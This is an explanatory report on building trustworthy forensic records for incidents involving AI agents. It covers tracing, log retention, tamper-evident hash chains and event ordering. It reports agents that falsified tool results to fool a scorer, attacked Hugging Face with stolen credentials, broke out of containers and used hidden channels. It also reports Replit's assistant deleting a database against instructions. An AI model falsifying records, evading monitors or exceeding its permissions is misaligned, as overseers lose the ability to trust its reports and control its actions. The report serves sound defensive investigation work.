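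The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, has a convention that programs passing on a trace identifier put `traceparent` and two related fields in a part of the request called `_meta`. If two programs put the identifier in different places, the link between their records would be lost even though both support tracing. Cole, who proposed the same convention for the Agent Client Protocol, gives the example of one program using `_meta.traceparent` while the other uses `_meta.otel.traceparent`.

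The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, which covers direct communication between agents, leaves tracing largely to existing business practice. It also allows agents to work together without revealing their plans, internal thoughts or tools. This helps companies keep their systems private, but it means an investigator may need records from each company involved.

Each A2A task has an ID, a context ID and a history, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. If the receiving agent passes another task to a third agent, these alone do not link the two tasks. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional addition that fills this gap with a nested list of the tools and agents that each agent called. It works across several agents only if they all support it.

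The sender's identity can also get separated from the message. The 2025 version of the A2A Protocol handles identity in the web request that carries the message. A company that saved the messages but not the requests might have the complete text of a conversation but no proof of who took part.

A more basic limitation of shared identifiers is that they follow requests, and information can pass between agents without a request linking them. Agents on the message board wrote by creating folders and read by listing them, and ordinary tracing would treat these actions as unrelated requests to a package server. A shared identifier also would not show which version of R's report P had in its input.

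### Who authorised the action

Tracing standards concentrate on what the software did, but investigators often also want to know on whose authority it acted. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) compares how well both kinds of question can be answered from records in six commercial and open formats. Solozobov ran his own reconstruction program on one example from each format and checked seven properties of the agent's decision. He also applied the program to public reports of a July 2025 incident in which Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a production database against explicit instructions.

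| Property | Formats with full information | Formats with partial information | Public reports on Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 of 6 | 1 | partial |
| Policy that applied | 3 of 6 | 0 | none |
| Identity of the operator | 5 of 6 | 0 | full |
| Authorisation | 5 of 6 | 0 | none |
| Model's reasoning | 0 of 6 | 0 | none |
| Action | 6 of 6 | 0 | full |
| State afterwards | 3 of 6 | 1 | partial |

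The formats scored between 42.9% and 85.7%, with partial information counted as half. These scores are not a sound basis for choosing a vendor, because each is based on a single handmade example that came with Solozobov's program, and nobody else checked the classifications. A different example, or different settings, could change a score considerably.

The zero in the reasoning row follows largely from a definition, because the program's rules class model reasoning as impossible to inspect from outside in all six formats. Gruber and Hilgert did find some reasoning text in OpenClaw's transcripts. The variation in the other rows is more useful. Even among examples meant to show the formats at work, half lacked the policy that applied to the action. From such a record, an investigator could establish that an agent deleted a table, but not whether it had broken a rule.

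### Asking agents to record their reasons

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose that agents record their reasons in a standard form as they work. Each step in their Agent Execution Record has three fields in addition to the tool calls: intent (why the agent chose the action), observation (what it concluded from the result) and inference (how that conclusion affects its strategy). The record also keeps each version of the agent's plan, the evidence for its final conclusion, and the chain of people and systems that delegated the task.

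Vispute and Kadam's main argument is that other records do not show an agent's intent. Suppose two agents are investigating a database outage, and both check the process that accepts connections. One is working through the system layer by layer, while the other has recognised a code in the error message. Their tool calls are identical, so a record of the calls doesn't show which reason each agent had. The agents might explain their reasons in their replies, but Vispute and Kadam point out that such explanations vary too much in form to compare reliably across thousands of runs.

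This is a good argument for a standard form, but the form does not ensure that the answers are true. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that an agent may produce a plausible explanation after the fact or fill the fields with empty phrases. Asking for reasons also changes the model's input, so keeping this record could change what the agent does. Vispute and Kadam suggest that asking often improves the agent's responses.

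To check at least the agent's actions, they would have separate programs log its tool calls, shell commands and file changes. Another program would compare these logs with the agent's own account. It could detect, for example, that an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call specified Ashburn, but not that an agent gave a false reason for an action it reported correctly.

Most of this is still a proposal. Vispute and Kadam describe a working implementation and mention a preliminary deployment, but they report no results on whether the stated reasons are accurate or help anyone understand an incident. Their plans include having experts rate 50 sampled steps. They give figures for only one comparison, an estimate of the storage needed for a stylised ten-step investigation. The new record would take 25 to 130 kilobytes, and repeated snapshots of the agent's state would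 take about 560. They defer records that combine several agents to future work.

In the database incident, P might have entered "remove unused tables" as its intent and "R found orders_old and orders unused" as its observation. Both entries would accurately report what P had in its input, but neither would show that R had asked for a check first.

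## How much can be kept, and how to tell what is missing

The exact model input is often the most useful field in an investigation. It is also the largest, because each call resends most of what earlier calls sent, but it costs little to keep with sensible storage. Storage cost is less of a limit than how long companies keep their logs and how much of them anyone can read.

### Storing exact inputs cheaply

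Suppose an agent makes 400 model calls, and each call adds 1,000 tokens to its history. The first input is 1,000 tokens long, the second 2,000 and the last 400,000. A harness that saves every input in full would store

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 400) = 1,000 × (400 × 401) / 2 = 80.2 million tokens.

A harness that saves only what each call added would store 400,000 tokens, about 200 times less than one that saves every call's full input. The difference grows with the length of the run, because doubling the number of calls doubles the total size of the additions but roughly quadruples that of the full inputs.

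Saving only the additions works as long as the history only grows. To recover the input of call 250, an investigator joins the first 250 additions. After a compaction, this produces a text the model never received. In the database incident, joining everything P had received by 09:32 would put R's warning back into P's input. Logging the summary as one more addition doesn't solve this unless the log also shows what the summary replaced. The same problem occurs if a harness shortens old tool results or changes the tool descriptions during a run.

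A better method is to store each piece of text once, under its hash, a short code of fixed length computed from the text. The same text always gives the same code, and two different texts practically never share one. For each call, the harness saves a list of the hashes of the pieces in the input, in input order. After the compaction, P's list would contain the hashes of its instructions, the summary and the few items that followed. R's full message would still be in storage, but its hash would not be on the list.

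The sizes below assume four bytes of text per token and 32 bytes per hash, the output length of SHA-256.

| What the harness saves for 400 calls | Size | Exact input after a compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Every input in full | 80.2 million tokens, about 320 MB | yes |
| Additions only | 400,000 tokens, about 1.6 MB | no |
| Each piece once, plus a list of hashes per call | 400,000 tokens and 80,200 hashes, about 4.2 MB | yes |

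For a single run, even 320 megabytes is easy to store. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments. For 30,000 runs of this size, the choice would be between about 9.6 terabytes and 125 gigabytes. Compaction narrows the gap somewhat. If the harness cut the history to 10,000 tokens whenever it reached 160,000, the full inputs would total about 31 million tokens, not counting the calls that wrote the summaries.

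The stored pieces must include everything the model received, even the markers the harness puts between messages. Saving one more hash per call, of the whole assembled input, lets an investigator confirm the rebuilt text is exact. Anything that changes on every call, such as the current time, should be a separate piece. Otherwise the harness will store a new copy of the surrounding text each time.

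### Sampling before and after the outcome is known

Many monitoring systems save space by keeping only some traces. They decide whether to keep a trace either when it starts (head sampling) or after it ends (tail sampling).

Head sampling has long been used in ordinary software. Google's Dapper system, for example, used it when following single requests through the company's many servers. Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010) reported in *Dapper* that the first production version kept about one trace in 1,024. This worked well for busy services, where almost any problem worth studying would soon happen again. They acknowledged that this rate could miss important events in services with less traffic, and were introducing a rate that adjusts to the traffic.

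An incident among agents may happen only once. At Dapper's original sampling rate, the chance of keeping the trace of a single harmful run is about 0.1%. If each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had produced a separate trace, the chance of keeping at least one would have been about 50%.

Head sampling can also keep one agent's side of a conversation and drop the other's. Agents that share a trace identifier can all follow the same sampling decision, so the system keeps or drops their work together. The agents on the message board shared no identifier, so a system that kept one run in ten would have kept both the writer and a given reader of a message only one time in a hundred.

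Tail sampling is better suited to rare harm, because the system can keep every run that ended in an error. However, it has to hold everything until the run ends, which may take days, and it can only act on trouble that is already visible. In the database incident, a rule that kept traces with errors would have discarded the important trace, because both deletions returned "ok" and the billing job failed 28 minutes later in a different program. A rule that also kept every trace with a destructive command would have caught it, but someone would have had to anticipate that kind of harm.

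For agents that can do serious damage, it is probably best to keep the full records of every run for some weeks and thin them out later. Storing the few megabytes from a run of 400 model calls costs far less than the run itself.

### Retention periods and privacy

Deleting records too early can do as much harm as never making them. OpenClaw's 24-hour limit on its runtime logs is unusually short, but even a month can be too short. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept API customers' inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, and some customers could arrange for it to keep none. A company that relied on OpenAI's copy would have had to notice an incident within 30 days at most.

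A 30-day log would have been too short for the message-board incident. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, 69 days after the first message on May 12. The log would have reached back only to June 20, so it would have covered the June 27 alert but not the training runs in May. OpenAI could examine those runs only because it had kept its own research runs for longer.

The main argument for short retention periods is privacy. An agent that manages someone's email reads the emails, so a complete log of its inputs copies part of the mailbox and exposes it to engineers and investigators who had no access to the original. Ezell and colleagues note that some information useful to investigators, such as chains of thought and browser histories, may be sensitive. Existing incident databases usually lack such material, partly because reporting to them is voluntary.

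If pieces are stored under hashes, the company can delete one private email and leave its hash in the lists. An investigator could still tell when the agent read something and which later calls included it, but not what it said. That may be enough to establish the order of events, though probably not to explain a decision that depended on the email.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act sets minimum rules for logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and systems in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

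The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which a system may present a risk, and help monitor it once it is in use. Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, Article 12 does not mention model inputs or messages between agents, so a company could argue that a log like the six lines in the database incident was enough.

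Two further articles set how long logs must be kept. *Article 19* (activeMind.legal) covers providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed and market it, and *Article 26* (European Commission) covers deployers, the organisations that use it. Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Each is responsible only for the logs under its own control. When a company runs agents on another company's model, the full record may therefore be divided between them.

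As of December 2026, none of these duties applies. An amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. One reason was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026.

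Even after those dates, the duties will not cover every system. A system put on the market before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An agent that maintains a company's database would usually not count as high-risk. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, so it probably would not have required OpenAI to log the July runs.

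The amending regulation also lets the Commission's AI Office order companies to retain data the office needs to check compliance, a power that may matter more to investigators. It applies to the systems the office supervises, including those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. An order could stop routine deletion after an incident, but it would not help if the company had already deleted the logs or never made them.

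A retention policy does not guarantee that the logs exist. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have such policies but often lack proof that the policies cover their particular AI systems and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### More text than anyone can read

A company that solves all these problems may end up with a record too long to read. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received average 2 million tokens each, they total 2.6 billion tokens, or nearly 2 billion English words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them once.

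AI models can read much faster. By the third visit, OpenAI had raised the researchers' limit to 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle for a model to process all 2.6 billion tokens in under seven minutes. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve separate sweeps over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or helping other agents. The model GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the relevant entries in every stretch of transcript, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports.

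The researchers estimate that the whole investigation used about $400,000 in credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. But reading and checking the AI analysts' work then became the bottleneck. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and for three of the twelve sweeps the researchers did not have time to take in much of the analysis. Checking was also slow, because a message or a line of reasoning often made little sense without a lot of surrounding text.

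The analysts also made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early sweep for deception missed tool calls that some agents had falsified, which the researchers found only after further work.

Some errors consistently favoured the agents under investigation. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with an innocuous description. The analyst's report did not say explicitly that this was deceptive. A second analyst, reviewing the case, suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying it was, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

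This is more troubling because GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident. The researchers saw no specific sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out, and they worried that reading about agents helping each other might encourage it to do the same. A model from another developer would have been a useful check on that risk, though it might well have made similar careless mistakes.

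Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But reading the whole record would have taken 65 years, so the practical choice was between using AI analysts and reading a tiny fraction of it. AI analysts are best relied on for claims that a person can check quickly. If an analyst reports that an agent did something at a certain point in a transcript, someone can look it up, but a report that no agent did it is much harder to verify.

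### Gaps that the record can reveal

Completeness is the share of relevant events that the record contains. An investigator can count the events in the record, but working out the share also requires an estimate of how many are missing.

A well-designed log makes some gaps easy to see. If the harness numbers each agent's events, a jump from 211 to 213 shows that one is missing. Numbering cannot show that a log stops too early, so the harness should also write a closing entry when the agent finishes. With hash lists, a hash with no text stored under it indicates a missing piece. The model provider's bill gives an independent count of model calls to check the log against.

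Logs can have gaps even when nobody deletes anything. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for AI agents that by default "fails open", meaning that when the recorder hits an error, it logs the error and lets the agent carry on. The agent can then keep acting while its record is incomplete. This is a reasonable default for most businesses, which would not want a recorder fault to stop their work. For an agent that can delete a database, however, it might be better to block destructive actions until the recorder works again.

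### Tracing messages to their writers

The transcripts from the July incident had no such aids, so Wijk and colleagues estimated their completeness by comparing them with the contents of the message board, which had come from the server rather than the transcripts. An agent, or a program it had started, must have written each message, so a complete set of transcripts should contain the action that wrote it. The researchers had an AI agent search the transcripts for the actions that wrote a random sample of messages. The share it found is an estimate of how much of the writing activity the transcripts cover.

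They first tried this on their second visit, with about 285 transcripts. Of 100 sampled messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search found the writers of only three. OpenAI then searched more closely for the writers of the same 15 and found six. A failed search therefore does not prove that the action is missing, so the method tends to underestimate completeness as long as the matches it finds are correct.

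Fifteen messages are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if six was the right count, the 95% confidence interval would run from 16% to 68%. OpenAI repeated the exercise with 2,000 messages, of which about 300 were clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and traced 25% of those. The earlier estimate of roughly 30% is based on this figure, with an allowance for some missed matches.

On the third visit, with about 1,300 transcripts, they drew a new sample of 100 messages from July 7 to 13. The AI agent traced 93 to the exact action and six only to an agent. It could not find the writer of the remaining one.

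The six show how a transcript can belong to the right agent and still be incomplete. Some messages were sent after the stored transcript ended. One of these appears to have come from a background program that an agent had set up to post whenever someone packed files into an archive, and the program was still posting three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. Other messages were sent during periods lost to container resets, which returned an agent's computing environment and history to an earlier state. After one such reset, an agent found its own messages on the board and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them.

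The transcripts include the agents behind 99% of the sampled messages but the exact actions behind only 93%, which gives two estimates of how complete the transcripts are.

A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty about both figures. For 99 out of 100, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the share *p* at which a result at least this good would have a probability of only 2.5%:

*p*¹⁰⁰ + 100 *p*⁹⁹ (1 − *p*) = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.946.

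The upper end, calculated the same way, is 99.97%, so the true share of messages whose writers are in the dataset could plausibly be anywhere from about 94.6% to almost 100%. Wijk and colleagues conclude that these agents wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. That is a fair best guess, but the sample alone does not quite guarantee it. The board held about 63,000 messages besides the files, so at the lower end about 3,400 would have come from agents missing from the dataset.

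For the 93 exact actions, the interval runs from 86% to 97%. The researchers put the share at a bit over 90%. A separate estimate, based on the frequency and length of container resets, suggests that resets removed 3–4% of the agents' activity.

A record that captures 93% of actions is very good for describing what agents generally did, but less useful for following a chain of messages from one agent to the next. If each action independently had a 93% chance of being recorded, the record of a ten-action chain would be complete less than half the time.

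### What message tracing cannot detect

Message tracing measures only the activity that leaves a message in the sampled record. An agent that posted constantly would affect the estimate far more than one that read the board and used what it found, which would not affect it at all if it never posted. The sample also left out the roughly 6,000 files that agents shared and any messages deleted before OpenAI copied the board.

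The sample also depended on what the researchers counted as a message. The area of the server they examined held about 20 million entries, and they worked with the 1.2 million that began with "zz", which the agents used to mark their messages. They checked the other 18.8 million with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that these did not look like deliberate communication, although most seemed to come from agents trying to cheat on hacking tasks.

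The most serious limitation is that agents may have used channels that nobody sampled. Some of the July agents had started another board on the same server about five hours before the main one. Others exchanged files through an outside service or through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through Artifactory, and the researchers' searches suggest that the channels outside it were minor. But the researchers were searching transcripts they already had, so they would probably have missed a channel used only by agents whose transcripts were missing.

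Partly by luck, the researchers found that agents were also passing messages in the descriptive fields of stored files. They had missed this channel in a sweep specifically for communication outside the main board, and found it in a different sweep for attempts to delete or change messages.

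## Whether the record can be trusted

Finding all the records is not enough if some of them are false. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists "our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that companies commonly make about their agents. The term "tamper-proof" conflates whether each entry was true when a program wrote it with whether anyone has changed it since, and an investigator has to check these separately.

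In the database incident, the log line showing that E deleted `orders` could be wrong because E's harness wrote "ok" although the database had refused the command, or because someone edited the line a day later. A hash chain, the usual protection for logs, helps only with later edits. It makes them detectable but doesn't prevent them, so engineers prefer to call such logs "tamper-evident".

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

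A hash chain links the entries of a log through hashes, the short codes described earlier. It includes the hash of each entry in the calculation for the next. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for deciding what agents may do, uses this rule:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, *n*, content of entry *n*)

Here are three entries from the database incident. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones, and the chain starts from an agreed value, 0000.

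| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P to E: "Please drop the tables R found unused: orders_old, orders." | 0000 | 4c1e |
| 2 | E: `DROP TABLE orders_old`, ok | 4c1e | 9a07 |
| 3 | E: `DROP TABLE orders`, ok | 9a07 | e35b |

Suppose someone later removes `orders` from P's message, so that E appears to have chosen that table itself. An investigator who recomputes the hash of entry 1 gets, say, 71d2 instead of 4c1e. Replacing 4c1e with 71d2 creates a mismatch at entry 2, because its hash was based on 4c1e. To hide the edit, its author must recompute every hash from entry 1 to the end of the log.

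Anyone who can write to the whole log can do that, because the rule isn't secret. One remedy is to mix a secret key into each hash. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 trials of a keyed chain on ten-entry logs. The trials covered five kinds of tampering, including changing, deleting and reordering entries, and the check caught every one. That result follows from the mathematics, so the trials mainly show that the code works. A keyed chain also doesn't protect against whoever holds the key, which is often the company whose conduct is in question.

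A better remedy is to store the latest hash, here e35b, with someone else. A rewritten chain would end in a different hash, so anyone with the original hash could see the mismatch.

### Deleted endings and false entries

Deleting the newest entries is easier than editing an old one. If someone removes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, and no hashes need to be recomputed. A secret key doesn't prevent this, because the remaining hashes are genuine. The log would then show that E deleted only `orders_old`, and an investigator might look elsewhere for the cause of the billing failure. The 500 trials included deleting a middle entry but not the last one.

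*BioFirewall* (2026) describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents that lets an investigator check a log against its latest hash and entry count, both kept elsewhere. If the system sends the hash there only once an hour, someone could still remove or rewrite up to an hour of entries without causing a mismatch.

The hash also has to be out of the operator's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log kept on the operator's own systems can show evidence of tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator. The options in *aiAuthZ* are storage where files can't be overwritten, or a public log. Few agent systems seem to do this yet. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found that only two of the approaches it surveyed protected their records against undetected changes at all.

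The design in *aiAuthZ* lets the company erase private text without breaking the chain, because it computes each entry's hash from a hash of the text rather than from the text itself. The hash lists described earlier also allow the company to erase the text.

None of this helps with an entry that was false from the start. If E's harness wrote "ok" for a command that the database had refused, the chain would preserve the error. A chain also cannot reveal an event that no program logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that its system protects the events it records but does not aim to guarantee that every event reaches it.

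### Recording outside the agent's reach

The best protection against false entries is a log written by a program the agent cannot influence. This matters even if the agent is not trying to deceive anyone. An agent with broad access to a machine could overwrite its own log while clearing disk space, and an agent that summarises its own work could report a step it planned but never took.

The programs that Vispute and Kadam use to log tool calls, shell commands and file changes are meant to produce logs that the agent can read but has no permission to change.

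The program that compares these logs with the agent's own account looks for calls the agent left out, which appear only in the independent logs, and calls the agent may have made up, which appear only in its account. For calls that appear in both, the program compares the tool's name and inputs. Suppose E reported checking whether any job used `orders` and then deleting the two tables. If the independent logs contained only the deletions, E probably never made the check.

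The program combines the results into a fidelity score between 0 and 1, though Vispute and Kadam have not yet published any scores. For an investigation, the list of mismatches is more useful than the score, because a high score could be misleading. An agent that reported 199 of its 200 calls correctly would have 99.5% coverage, even if the missing call was the one that deleted the database.

Also, these programs may not be fully separate from the agent. The one that logs shell commands runs in the agent's own container, so it is reliable only if the agent doesn't gain control of that container. Some of the July agents broke out of theirs. A recorder on a separate machine would be safer.

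Vispute and Kadam check the agent's account, but the harness can be wrong as well. *Hearsay* (2026) assumes that the harness might omit, invent or alter entries. Since every harness has to call the model, a separate process logs each request to the model and each reply. It keeps this log in a hash chain outside the harness, and a public service timestamps the latest entry. A program then compares the log with the harness's record and looks for material that appears in only one of them.

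In the database incident, a log of P's model calls would be the most valuable independent record. The database's own log could confirm what E deleted, but not what P had read. The log of P's calls would show that R's warning was in the request that produced the summary and missing from the later request. An investigator could find the loss even if the harness had never recorded the compaction.

*Hearsay* also found that giving readers the outside log did not improve their answers, so it uses a program to compare the two records instead. Most of what the readers cited from the log was the agent's own words. An accurate log of model calls proves that the model produced a sentence, but the sentence may still be false.

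### Comparing records with different writers

Comparing two records is useful only if an error in one is unlikely to appear in the other. A transcript and a trace written by the same harness will usually agree even when both are wrong. In the July incident, the match between OpenAI's preserved files and Hugging Face's log was convincing partly because neither company had written the other's record.

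Zhao illustrates the method with an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. To make this testable, he narrows it to emails with attachments sent in March. Before each one is sent, a person must have approved a permission that names the recipient and the attachment. The agent logs what it sent, an authorisation server logs the permissions, and a mail gateway logs the deliveries, all in separate records.

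For one email, all three records match. The server logged the approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged sending the email three seconds later, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient a second after that. For another email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, and the gateway shows a delivery, but the server has no record of a matching approval. From the agent's log alone, this email would have looked approved. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy and the firm's claim is false.

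For a third email, the server's log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. Zhao classes this case as undecidable because the lost log may have recorded the permission. This is the right answer, though a company under pressure to close an investigation may be tempted to treat a missing permission as proof that nobody gave one, or to dismiss a missing log as unimportant.

### NovaFabric's sealed runs

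NovaFabric, the open-source recorder mentioned earlier, combines several of these protections. When a run ends, it hashes the evidence files it has collected and lists the hashes in a manifest. Sealing the run then adds a signature, a timestamp and an entry in a log designed to be append-only. If someone changes a file afterwards, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and changing the manifest invalidates the signature.

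Seyedkazemi Ardebili, NovaFabric's developer, stresses that an intact seal may still be untrustworthy. A signature proves only that the signer had a certain key, which could belong to anyone. Anyone can also set up a timestamping service and sign whatever time they like, so NovaFabric marks a timestamp as "unanchored" unless it comes from an authority the investigator has chosen to trust. The checking software also needs scrutiny, because before version 0.107 it could accept some timestamps whose signatures it could not verify.

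The table gives the state of the main parts as of October 2026, according to the developer's own labels.

| Part of NovaFabric | Status |
|---|---|
| Signing, timestamping and logging a run on one machine | works, but is off by default |
| Recording model and tool calls through a separate program | works |
| Rating how firmly a signing key is tied to a known identity | experimental |
| Having outside witnesses countersign the log | experimental |
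| Lodging checkpoints of NovaFabric's separate ledger with an outside party | planned |
| A "seal or abort" mode for recording runs | planned |
| Keeping the signing key in dedicated hardware | a design idea, with no code yet |

The parts that work today are better at showing that a record has not changed than at showing that it was accurate in the first place. NovaFabric usually records calls from inside the agent's own program, and the agent can write to the folder that holds the evidence. After the run, NovaFabric treats that folder as untrusted and checks it for certain kinds of planted file. But it computes the hashes only at the end, so they cannot show whether the agent altered an ordinary file before then. The separate recording program is the better choice for an agent that might interfere with its own record.

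### Falsified results in the July transcripts

Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, all of which seemed to be small tests. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none of them affected the logs its graders or monitors see.

Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that no agent changed a log after the fact. Wijk and colleagues found no successful case of that either. Agents did edit some log files within their reach, but a different mechanism produced the transcripts that the researchers read. On this interpretation, the transcripts were unaltered, but some of the results in them were false from the start. This is probably what happened, but OpenAI's statement is then less reassuring than it sounds, because a false result in an unaltered log can still mislead a monitor.

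The statements would also be compatible if OpenAI's graders and monitors used a different log that the false results never reached. But Wijk and colleagues suspect that a model checking how agents had obtained their flags would have read transcripts like the ones the researchers had. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what its graders and monitors received for the tool calls in the 96 transcripts where the researchers found clear evidence of falsification.

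Establishing whether there were other cases would be harder. The 96 are a minimum, because the search missed some falsified results, including those of the agent that started the main board. Wijk and colleagues also looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they acknowledge that a successful enough attempt might leave no sign in a transcript. They argue that if agents had gone that far, some cases between the obvious tests and perfect concealment should have turned up. This argument is good for agents that shared their progress on a message board, but weaker for an agent that worked alone.

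In the cases the researchers saw, agents that reasoned about changing their transcripts wanted to fool the automated scorer, not a human investigator. This is somewhat reassuring, but an investigator reads the same tool results as the scorer, so a false result can mislead both.

The message board provides a partial check because its contents came from the server. The researchers traced sampled messages to the actions that wrote them and confirmed that those actions had taken place, but this covers only the posting of messages. The server's copy could also have been altered, since OpenAI made it on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran the server. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way, but they had no transcripts from July 19 to check.

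## The order of events and the path of influence between messages

Log entries can be accurate and still appear in the wrong order, because each computer timestamps them with its own clock. Lecture slides from UC Irvine give the example of an airline with several booking servers. Server A sells the last seat on a flight at 9:15:32 by its own clock, then tells server B that the flight is full. B's clock runs more than five minutes behind A's, so B logs the message at 9:10:10. Anyone who merges the two logs by time will conclude that A sold a ticket five minutes after the flight was full.

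Much smaller errors would matter in the database incident, where only six seconds separate P's order from E's first deletion. If the clock on E's machine ran ten seconds slow, the log would show the deletions at 09:32:11 and 09:32:12, before the order at 09:32:15. E would seem to have deleted the tables without being told to.

Good synchronisation prevents most such errors, since well-synchronised clocks usually agree to within a fraction of a second and agents often take several seconds over a step. But an investigator who combines logs from several companies may not know how far apart their clocks were. Even perfect clocks show only when two events happened, not whether information about the first could have reached the agent responsible for the second.

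### Ordering events by the messages between them

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined the order of events without using clocks at all. He treated a system as a set of processes that send each other messages, where each process has its own sequence of events. For an incident among agents, each agent can count as one process. Event *a* happened before event *b*, written *a* → *b*, in three cases:

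- *a* and *b* belong to the same process, and *a* comes first
- *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is the receipt of that message
- *a* → *c* and *c* → *b* for some third event *c*.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. This means that no chain of messages leads from one to the other, so neither could have affected the other. Despite the name, concurrent events can be hours apart.

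Suppose that in the database incident R also reads the billing job's code at 09:31:50 and discovers that it uses `orders`, but tells nobody. No message carried this discovery to P or E, so it is concurrent with everything they did. An investigator might still suspect P of ignoring it, because by the clock it came 25 seconds before P's order. But P has a kind of alibi, since the news could not have reached it in time. Mattern's *Logical Time* mentions alibis as an everyday case of such reasoning.

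Lamport also showed how to number events so that if *a* → *b*, then *a* has the smaller number. Each process keeps a counter, raises it between any two of its events, and sends the current value with every message. When a process receives a message, it sets its counter higher than the value in the message and no lower than the counter's present value, usually by adding one to the larger of the two.

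Concurrent events also get numbers, and one is often smaller, so a smaller number does not prove that one event happened before another. Vector clocks, which Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern proposed independently in the late 1980s, remove this ambiguity. Each process keeps a list of counters, one for every process in the system. It adds one to its own counter at each event and sends the whole list with each message. The receiver compares that list with its own, keeps the larger value for each counter, then adds one to its own counter. Event *a* happened before event *b* exactly when no counter in *a*'s list is larger than the matching one in *b*'s, and at least one is smaller.

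| Event | Lamport clock | Vector clock (R, P, E) |
|---|---|---|
| R sends its report | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| R discovers that billing uses `orders` | 2 | (2, 0, 0) |
| P's harness receives the report | 2 | (1, 1, 0) |
| P's harness compacts the history | 3 | (1, 2, 0) |
| P sends the order | 4 | (1, 3, 0) |
| E's harness receives the order | 5 | (1, 3, 1) |
| E deletes `orders_old` | 6 | (1, 3, 2) |
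| E deletes `orders` | 7 | (1, 3, 3) |

R's discovery has the Lamport number 2 and the deletion of `orders` has 7, which is possible with or without a chain of messages between them. The vector clocks show that the two events are concurrent, because the discovery's clock, (2, 0, 0), has a larger first entry than the deletion's, (1, 3, 3), but a smaller second entry. R's entry in the deletion's clock is 1, so of R's events, only the first could have influenced the deletion.

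Sorting events by Lamport number produces a timeline that is consistent with every message, though other timelines usually are too. Vector clocks lose less information but take more space. With 1,200 agents, every message would have to carry 1,200 counters. An investigator can instead calculate the vector clocks afterwards from a log that links each sent message to its receipt.

Both kinds of clock depend on a record of every channel. If R had written its discovery in a shared file and P had read it, a log that omitted file access would make the two events look concurrent, and the alibi would be false. This is a risk in the July incident because the agents used several channels.

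### From possible influence to actual use

Lamport describes *a* → *b* as meaning that *a* could have causally affected *b*. The relation is therefore useful for ruling out influence, but cannot confirm it. For example, everything R did before sending its report happened before E's deletions, including work unrelated to either table.

The result also depends on what counts as receiving a message. Lamport notes that receipt might mean when a computer registers a message's arrival or when a program handles it, and that this choice affects the order of events. For agents, these moments can be minutes apart because a harness may hold a message before the model sees it. The table above counts the report as received when P's harness got it. The vector clock therefore counts the warning as a possible influence on P's order, although the compaction had already removed the warning from P's input.

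An investigator therefore needs three stronger relations. Exposure means the message was in the model input when the agent acted. Uptake means the agent's reasoning or action shows that it used the message. Dependence means the action would have been less likely, or would not have happened, without the message.

| Relation | Evidence needed | In the database incident |
|---|---|---|
| Happened before | linked sendings and receipts | R's report came before P's order |
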